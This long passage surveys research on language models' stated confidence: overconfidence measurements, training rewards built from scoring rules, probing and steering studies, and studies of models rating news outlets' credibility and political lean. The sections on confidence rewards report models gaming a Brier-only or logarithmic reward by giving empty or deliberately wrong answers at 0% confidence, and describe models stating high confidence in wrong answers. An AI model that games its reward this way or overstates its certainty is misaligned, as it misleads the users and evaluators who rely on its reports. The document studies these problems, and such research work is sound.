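The way the test was built also makes high errors more likely. Its makers kept exact-answer questions only if several leading models had got them wrong, and the regression account predicts overconfidence on questions chosen for their difficulty. Mistakes in the answer key add to the measured overconfidence, because a model that is confidently right on a question with a wrong key is counted as confidently wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

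Models show similar gaps between confidence and accuracy on other hard factual questions. *MSQA* (July 2026) tested knowledge of particular cultures and found an ECE of 0.341 for GPT-5.2 at high effort and 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models seem much better calibrated when labelling texts. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (September 2026), Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 each had a median ECE near 0.07.

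Two leading models can also differ sharply in how well their confidence tracks accuracy on the same task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, running each question three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, with a mean of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 got 89.4% right overall. It stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, with a mean of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. Its confidence was less reliable between 80% and 89%, where 65% of its 20 answers were right.

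The sample is small because the three runs of each question are not independent, but the Wilson interval for 82.9% of 41 questions runs from about 69% to 91%, well below 98.5%. Marking errors are a bigger concern, since Sánchez found that the software had rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants corrected 46 marks across the whole study and raised accuracy by an average of about three points for each model and condition. That alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of nearly 16 points.

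The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each on 12 August 2026, then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers removed problems that had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false statement, which left 87. The model's mean forecast was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%), with proofs checked by computer. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 that a constant forecast of 10% would have scored.

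These are forecasts made before the attempt, not confidence in finished answers, and the model used them to choose the problems. If forecasts are noisy, many of the highest ones will be too high by chance. That would produce overconfidence on the chosen problems even without any general bias, though a gap of 51 points is still very large.

The forecasts were better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating the chance of success. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with a forecast of at least 75% (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.714, but this estimate is uncertain because it rests on only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. The ranking would have helped a mathematician with a limited computing budget choose which conjectures to try first.

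## Why stated confidence goes wrong, and what training changes

Researchers have traced overconfidence to how developers grade models, the preferences used in training, and a weak link between the number a model writes and its internal information about its chance of being right. Training can strengthen that link, but mostly on questions like those in the training data.

### Tests that reward guessing

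*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

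Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". One of them is Humanity's Last Exam, although its leaderboard also reports calibration error. As a remedy, they propose telling the model a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. A threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9 points, and a threshold of 0.75 needs 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip).

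This argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why a model would write "95%" next to a guess. An ordinary test grades only the answer, so "30%" would get the same score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Binary Rewards* what can happen to stated confidence when nothing rewards its accuracy. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two separate paragraphs. The reward was one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise.

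Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When the researchers then asked the model for its confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50, the same to two decimal places as if it had answered "100%" every time. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which also matches a constant 100%. The model was already very overconfident before this training, and the reward made the overconfidence worse.

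### Reward models that favour high numbers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reward models used in preference training give a reply a higher reward just because it states high confidence. They took replies from pairs in which one was labelled as better, made two copies of each reply, and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the reply was the worse one of its pair.

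Leng and colleagues also compared two chat models before and after preference training, using multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models' confidence scores were spread across the scale from 0 to 10 before the training and were mostly near the top afterwards.

The reward models' bias is a plausible cause of this change. But in the researchers' own training runs, ordinary preference training worsened calibration even though they had not added requests for confidence scores to the prompts, so the reward model would have had few, if any, confidence scores to reward. It may also score a confident tone higher, and training on those rewards may then raise the chat model's stated confidence, but the experiment did not test this.

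The researchers tried two remedies. One was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on the better reply and low confidence on the worse one. On the mathematics test GSM8K, this lowered the ECE of a Llama model by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

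adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and the average is of recent rewards. If the average is 1.0 and a reply earns 1.6, stating a confidence of 0.9 raises its reward to 2.08, and stating 0.2 lowers it to 1.24. If the reply earns only 0.4, high confidence lowers its reward and low confidence raises it.

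Neither remedy needs an answer key, which keeps their cost low. But both train the chat model to match the reward model's scores, so high confidence in a persuasive wrong answer can still be rewarded. The second formula is also linear in s, like absolute error, so the best report is always 0 or 1.

### Probes, steering and the internal signal

While a model processes text, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to the activations to predict something, such as whether the model will answer correctly. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the prediction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

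A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers test for an effect by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model is writing and checking whether the output changes.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, recorded the share of right answers, and fitted a probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. The cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

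Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in the small model Gemma 3 4B. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia questions, while a probe of its last layer reached 0.805.

The cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, and the two probes used activations from different prompts. Miao and Ungar also computed directions by subtracting the average activations for low confidence or accuracy from those for high. With the prompt that asked only for a rating, the cosine between these directions reached 0.26. The two signals are thus poorly aligned but may not be completely separate.

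The steering results are more direct evidence. For each question, the researchers used 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, then took the difference between the activations behind high and low scores. Adding or subtracting this difference moved the average confidence of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems from 45% to as high as 86% or as low as 18%. A difference computed from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on trivia and general knowledge questions, though its effect on Qwen2.5-7B was small.

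They then used the first probe to estimate the chance of success on each question, and steered by the amount that would bring the stated confidence to that level on average. These are the results on mathematics problems.

| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4-fold |

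Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, which doesn't match these figures from their table. The steering also has limited practical use, since anyone who can run the probe could use its estimate directly instead of the written number. The experiment is more valuable as evidence that a model's stated confidence can change a great deal while its ability to solve the problem stays the same.

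When a model had to give both a confidence rating and a solution in response to one prompt, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt puts the rating before the solution, so the model had not yet done any reasoning when it gave the number. The result therefore doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that confidence is better calibrated when it is stated after reasoning.

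### Confidence stored after the answer

Miao and Ungar cite *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind studied when a model computes the confidence it states. The model might work it out only when a prompt asks for it, or it might form a judgement while answering, store it in its activations and retrieve it later. The researchers mostly used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, with the request for a confidence rating placed after the answer.

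The evidence favours the view that the model stores its confidence just after answering. A model of this kind can use only earlier text, so at the line break just after the answer it has no information that a request for confidence will follow. Yet steering the activations at that line break changed the confidence the model stated later, while steering one token after it had no effect. Steering at the line break worked best in layers 21 to 25, and steering where the model writes its rating worked best in layers 30 to 35.

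The researchers also copied activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence stated for a high-confidence one, even though the question and answer stayed the same. In another test, they blocked information from the line break while the model wrote its rating. This changed the rating in up to 21% of cases, about twice as often as in a control test. Blocking information from the question and answer had no more effect than the control. These interventions changed only some ratings, so storage at the line break is probably the main route but not the only one.

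The stored judgement is more than a copy of token confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better a guide to accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

The DeepMind study shows where the stated number comes from, and Miao and Ungar show that it misses useful information. These findings fit together if the stored judgement leaves out some of the information about accuracy that a probe can find. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies asked for confidence at different times. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances before answering, when there was no answer to judge. Both studies included a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so fitting both probes at the line break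 after its answers would test the explanation directly.

If the information is already there, training should be able to improve the model's stated confidence without changing how it solves problems. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that most of a model's errors came with high confidence before calibration training and with low confidence afterwards, while its reasoning was no less accurate.

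### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues added one term to the usual reward for a right answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence,

reward = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, with its sign reversed. At first sight this seems to invite cheating, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. The expected reward shows that this doesn't pay. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

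expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the chance that its answer is right. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0.

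The weight on correctness matters. If a right answer is worth λ points instead of one, the best expected reward is

λp − p(1 − p) = p² − (1 − λ)p

With λ = 0.5, this is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer would earn a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. One point is the smallest reward for a correct answer that avoids this problem at every level of difficulty. Even then, the incentive to try is weak on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 5% adds only 0.0025 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under ordinary grading.

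Damani and colleagues confirmed that the cheating is a real risk. When they rewarded only a good Brier score, the model's accuracy fell to zero, and its calibration was perfect because it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. They also tried the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, alongside one point for a right answer. The best expected reward is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

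With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for a real attempt is negative when the probability of a correct answer, p, is below about 65%, so a model can earn more by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong. On a task that involved predicting random draws from five options, the model trained with this score nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the Brier score made real predictions and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not resort to deliberately wrong answers and was only slightly worse than the Brier version, so a flaw in the reward does not always lead to this behavior.

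### Results on and off the training data

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared training with the new reward to ordinary training, and to using a second model trained only to judge the first model's answers.

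| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

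On HotpotQA, the new reward almost removed the calibration error, though accuracy was about one point lower than with ordinary training. On the other datasets, ECE was less than half that of ordinary training, but at 0.21 it was still high, about as bad as GPT-4's average in Xiong and colleagues' 2023 tests. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, more often on unfamiliar datasets than on HotpotQA.

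An average over six datasets can hide large differences between them. On CommonsenseQA, every method got about 90% of the answers right. The model trained only for right answers stated 85% to 100% confidence on all kinds of questions, so it looked well calibrated on that dataset by accident.

The new method also has the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving the number. The analysis helped, but the reward mattered more. Without the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving out the analysis is a reasonable compromise for someone who wants short replies, because it cut the average length from 249 tokens to 113.

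### Training on every possible number

Reinforcement learning uses only the numbers that the model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead used the probability that the model assigned to every whole number from 0 to 100. If πᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, the loss for one answer is

loss = Σᵢ πᵢ (y − i/100)²

This is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it drew its confidence many times. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected loss is

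Σᵢ πᵢ (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when the model always writes the number closest to its chance of being right, so a model with a two-thirds chance should always write 67%. The method needs only a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, not the success rates that Lin and colleagues used.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other question sets: school mathematics, trivia, questions that need several implicit steps, and questions built around common misconceptions. The right-hand columns below are simple averages over those four sets.

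| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before | After | ECE on four other sets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

Llama and Ministral improved much more on the training task than on other tasks, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment. Qwen remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA, so training with a sound loss function does not guarantee that a particular model will become well calibrated.

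### Too few low scores to learn from

If a model almost never states low confidence, reinforcement learning has few low scores to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports confidence scores for mathematics answers sampled from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the scores were below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly had high scores.

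The mathematics of the update explains why this matters. If πᵢ is the probability of writing confidence value i, uᵢ is its expected reward and ū is the average reward over all values, then the push towards value i is

push = πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

Training with a Brier reward gives only a weak push towards confidence values that the model rarely writes. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the model states its confidence as either 95% or 40%. The expected reward from the Brier term is −0.5425 for writing 95% and −0.24 for writing 40%. If the model writes 40% in one reply out of ten, the push towards it is 0.027. If it does so in one reply out of a thousand, the push is 0.0003, about 90 times weaker. Sampling makes this worse, because a rare value may never appear. In Damani and colleagues' set-up, with 32 replies per question, a value with a probability of one in a thousand would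 be missing for about 97% of questions. ConfTuner doesn't depend on sampling, but its loss gives the same weak push to rare values, which might be one reason Qwen improved so little.

The researchers applied Damani and colleagues' reward to Qwen3-8B and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its stated confidence between a few common values but did not learn to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

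Damani and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. Their Qwen2.5-7B also started out very overconfident, but its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA, but from 0.59 to 0.71 on the six other datasets. Some training runs can therefore overcome the obstacle of confidence scores that start out concentrated in a narrow range.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 replies are right, each right reply gets (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and each wrong one gets (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. The average target still equals the success rate of 0.4, but the targets also train the model to give right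 answers higher scores than wrong answers to the same question.

The examples include equal numbers of replies for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state its confidence from all the replies, but learns its reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat mistakes. Starting from this stage improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar.

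Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B on examples that included almost no low confidence scores. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. Following a plan registered in advance, he then kept only the questions for which the model's most common answer was right. He did this to avoid training the model on wrong answers, but it removed nearly all the low targets.

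The attempt failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered plan, this result meant stopping the project.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Of the answers given 95%, 77.1% were right, as were 22.3% of those given 5%. The scores therefore help separate right answers from wrong ones, but they are poor estimates of the chance that an answer is right. Accuracy was again lower than before training, at 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training examples can't be the main reason, because accuracy had fallen just as much without them. The higher AUROC comes from an unplanned analysis of one small model, so it needs repeating.

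### Consistency in place of accuracy

Training can also teach a model something other than what its developers intended. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten small open models to predict the probability they would give to the right option of a multiple-choice question. The models made the prediction before answering, much as in Kadavath and colleagues' work on P(IK). On topics held out of training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training, measured from the numbers the models wrote, and 0.73 afterwards, measured with a probe. Because the measurement method also changed, the increase isn't due to training alone. The result is also only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

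The researchers then compared the trained predictions with the models' consistency. For a question with M options, where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j,

consistency = 1 + (Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / ln M

Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. If the 97% option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is 0.01.

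Whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how similar the test questions were to the training data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on different kinds of arithmetic, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained and tested on different medical topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its predictions were far too high on many medical questions for which it reliably chose the same wrong option. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

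Consistency is still a useful signal, because a model that performs well on a subject is usually consistent when it is right. Like agreement among repeated replies, it fails when the model has learned something false. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no internal sign that a false answer it has learned is wrong. Anyone using a model trained for calibration should therefore test it on the subject they will use it for, and look especially at the wrong answers it gives every time.

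## Credibility scores for news outlets and claims

A model can also score text that people wrote or published. For news outlets, researchers can only compare the scores with experts' ratings, usually by rank correlation. Scores for single claims are easier to test, because a claim can be true or false.

### Ratings of 7,523 news sites

Yang and Menczer gave nine models only the domain name of a news site, such as reuters.com. They asked for a credibility rating between 0 and 1 with a short explanation, and told the model to return −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. The models were four from OpenAI (including GPT-4o and o1-mini), three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and two versions of Google's Gemini. All nine date from 2024 and have since had successors, so the exact figures are out of date.

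Yang and Menczer took the experts' ratings from Lin, Lasser and colleagues, who had compared six sets of ratings and combined them into a single list. To remove dead sites, Yang and Menczer kept only the 7,523 that also appeared in a 2022 popularity ranking. Within each family, larger models more often returned −1 instead of a rating, and every model did so more often for less popular sites. Only 3,077 sites, or 41%, got a rating from every model.

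Smaller models rated more sites but misidentified more of them. The site aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five of the nine models mistook it for the Animal Legal Defense Fund and scored it between 0.8 and 1. A sixth, o1-mini, attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and scored it 0.7. The other three returned −1, the best answer any model gave. Someone who sees only the score can't tell such a mistake from a real rating, so it is worth asking for the explanation too.

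On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts. That 0.50 is modest, even though some sets of expert ratings agree with each other no better, because the expert list combines six sets and should be less noisy than any one of them. The older GPT-3.5 also had a correlation of 0.50 with the experts, so newer and larger models did no better.

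Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data, which overlaps between companies. In that case they would also share mistakes, and asking several models would help little. If k models each correlate at r with the experts and at s with one another, the average of their ranks correlates with the experts at about

k r / √(k + k(k − 1)s)

With k = 9, r = 0.50 and s = 0.79, this gives 0.55. An unlimited number of such models would reach only r/√s = 0.56, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a rating is right.

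*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) found much the same pattern. It compared nine models' ratings of the country's 20 most popular outlets with those of journalism experts. On average, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with each other and 0.45 with the experts' ratings. With only 20 outlets, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.74.

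Models that rank things in a similar order can still differ in how strict they are. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), several models rated articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, for political neutrality. All of them found more bias in Grokipedia. Their ratings of an article matched exactly only 24% of the time but were within one point 88% of the time. These ratings measured neutrality, not credibility, but the same problem would affect anyone who chooses a credibility cut-off using one model's scores and then switches models.

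### Political leaning of the outlets

To test for political bias, Yang and Menczer used earlier research that had matched Twitter accounts with US voter records. It gave each site a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it, to +1, if only Republicans did. They counted sites below zero as left-leaning and sites above zero as right-leaning, which left 2,683 sites to compare. For each site they calculated

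bias score = model's rating − experts' rating

and then tested whether the average bias score differed between left-leaning and right-leaning sites.

With the ordinary prompt, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites higher, relative to the experts, than right-leaning ones. GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no statistically significant difference. Yang and Menczer then added a line to the prompt such as "You identify as a Republican on the US political spectrum". In the Republican role, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites, and in the Democratic role, all except o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones. In the Independent role, five models showed no significant bias and four still favoured left-leaning sites. Ratings in the Independent role also matched the experts' ratings better than the default ratings did, and averaging the ratings from all three roles worked about as well.

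The results for the nine models are t-statistics (the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error). They don't give the size of the bias in rating points. A model that rates more sites tends to have a larger t-statistic for the same difference, so the model with the largest t-statistic is not necessarily the most biased.

A larger sample could not solve the main problem, which is that the experts' ratings are the yardstick. What the test measures is

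measured lean = model's lean − experts' lean

A measured liberal lean of 0.05 could mean that the model favours left-leaning sites by 0.05, that the experts favour right-leaning sites by 0.05, or a mixture of the two. The test shows that models and experts differ along political lines, but not which are closer to the truth.

Subtracting the experts' ratings from the model's can also create the appearance of a political lean if the model stretches or compresses the experts' scale. Left-leaning sites in this dataset tended to have higher expert ratings. Suppose they average 0.8 and right-leaning sites average 0.6. A model that rates every site at 1.5 times the experts' rating minus 0.4, regardless of the site's politics, would average 0.8 for the left and 0.5 for the right, so it would seem to mark down the right by 0.1. A model that rates every site at half the experts' rating plus 0.4 would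 average 0.8 and 0.7, and would seem to favour the right by 0.1. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning sites with the same expert rating would avoid this problem.

Two other studies had similar results. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three models label outlets as reliable or unreliable. Among outlets that the rating company NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models labelled right-leaning ones "unreliable" much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Prama and Islam found that six of nine models favoured Bangladesh's left-leaning Awami League in their credibility ratings. Both studies measured bias by comparing the models with expert ratings, so they have the same limitation.

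### Experts and political camps

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three open models' ratings of 27 US and 20 German outlets with those of experts and members of the public from different political camps. The expert ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the public's ratings of the US outlets came from a YouGov survey on trust in the media. The rank correlations for credibility in the US are as follows.

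| Ratings by | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

All three models' ratings were closer to Democrats' ratings than to Republicans', but the gap was even wider for the experts' ratings. A model that copied Media Bias/Fact Check exactly would have a correlation of 0.72 with Democrats and −0.47 with Republicans. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore argue that a model's apparent left-leaning bias may come from agreement with experts rather than from its own politics. This is a fair point, though the experts may not be right.

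The figures for Independents look odd, because the models agree with the experts, and the experts agree with Independents, but the models don't agree with Independents. If one set of ratings has a correlation of a with a second set, and the second has a correlation of b with a third, the correlation between the first and the third must be at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For Mixtral, a = 0.84 and b = 0.77 give a minimum of 0.30, but the table has 0.08, probably because the models rated each outlet more than once. The prompts used each source's own scale, so a model rated "factual reporting" for the comparison with experts and "trustworthiness" for the comparison with the public. Its ranking of the outlets must have changed considerably between the two. Some of the gap between 0.8 for experts and 0.4 for Democrats may therefore come from the change of question. Also, with only 27 outlets,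 a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7.

For German outlets, the models' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.86 to 0.93. The German survey divided people into seven camps, and the pattern was less clearly political. Llama's ratings correlated more strongly with those of the "liberal right" (0.57) than with those of either left-wing camp (0.45 and 0.54). The models' agreement with people who reject the mainstream media was low, at 0.17 to 0.43, but the experts' correlation with this group was −0.08.

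These correlations with experts are much higher than the 0.50 Yang and Menczer found. This may be because all 47 outlets are well known enough to appear in national surveys, or because the models saw the experts' ratings during training. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of their data sources and found at least one in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations and 0.04% of Llama's. A model can use a memorised rating without naming its source, so the share of explanations where this happened could be much higher. High agreement with a public list of ratings is therefore poor evidence that a model could accurately rate an outlet missing from the list.

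### Cues on the page

Loru and colleagues studied what models base their ratings on. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the homepage text of 2,302 English-language outlets, about half of which NewsGuard considers reliable. The prompt told the models to judge only the page's contents. The models correctly labelled 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini labelled a third of those "unreliable".

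For outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high or low in credibility, the models' labels matched its ratings more than 90% of the time. But GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of the medium-credibility outlets "unreliable", Llama 66%, and Gemini about half. The prompt allowed only two labels, so the models couldn't rate an outlet as medium.

The models also listed keywords to explain each label. For unreliable outlets they often gave "sensationalism", "conspiracy" and "bias", and for reliable ones "local news", "factual reporting" and "neutral language". The words they picked out as decisive from unreliable pages included "trump", "biden", "deep state" and "natural cures". Keywords that summarised a page's content were similar for both groups, which suggested to Loru and colleagues that tone and framing matter more than topic. However, the output format put the label before the keywords, so the keywords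 were written after the decision and may not include what caused it.

When Loru and colleagues gave the models only the web address, the labels matched NewsGuard's almost as well. The F1 score, on which 1 means perfect classification, fell only from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.85 to 0.78 for Gemini. The outlet's name therefore gave the models most of the information they needed. A homepage normally displays that name too, so telling a model to judge only the contents does not hide which outlet it is rating.

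### The name on the masthead

*Brand-as-Memory* tests the effect of the name directly, using vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. The researchers made screenshots of six neutral news articles and changed the outlet's name at the top. They had tried asking for a written rating from 1 to 7, but the replies were unusable. Instead, they asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and subtracted the model's internal score for "No" from its score for "Yes". This difference, L, is the log-odds of "Yes", and it converts to a probability by the formula

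P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, L averaged +6.32 with the name of *The New York Times* and −4.59 with that of the *National Enquirer*. Changing only the name therefore moved the probability of "Yes" from 99.8% to 1%. Scores for the eight outlets tested had a rank correlation of 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, though with so few outlets the interval runs from 0.26 to 1. There were also clear errors, such as a score of +1.48, or 81%, for the *Daily Mail*, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low.

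The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. A badly sourced article under a respected name got +1.58 (83%), and a well-sourced one under a tabloid's name got −1.00 (27%). In a regression with both factors on the same scale, the name had 1.8 times the effect of the sourcing. The next table gives this ratio for seven models. A value above 1 means the cue had a larger effect than the sourcing.

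| Model | Outlet's name | Web domain | Named author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The outlet's name outweighed the article's sourcing in five of the seven models, while an author's name did not outweigh it in any. Some of the outlet's influence is reasonable, because the question asked about the news source, not the article, and an outlet's record is relevant evidence. The model could also tell good sourcing from bad. When the researchers asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet. An instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect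 of the outlet's name by 89%.

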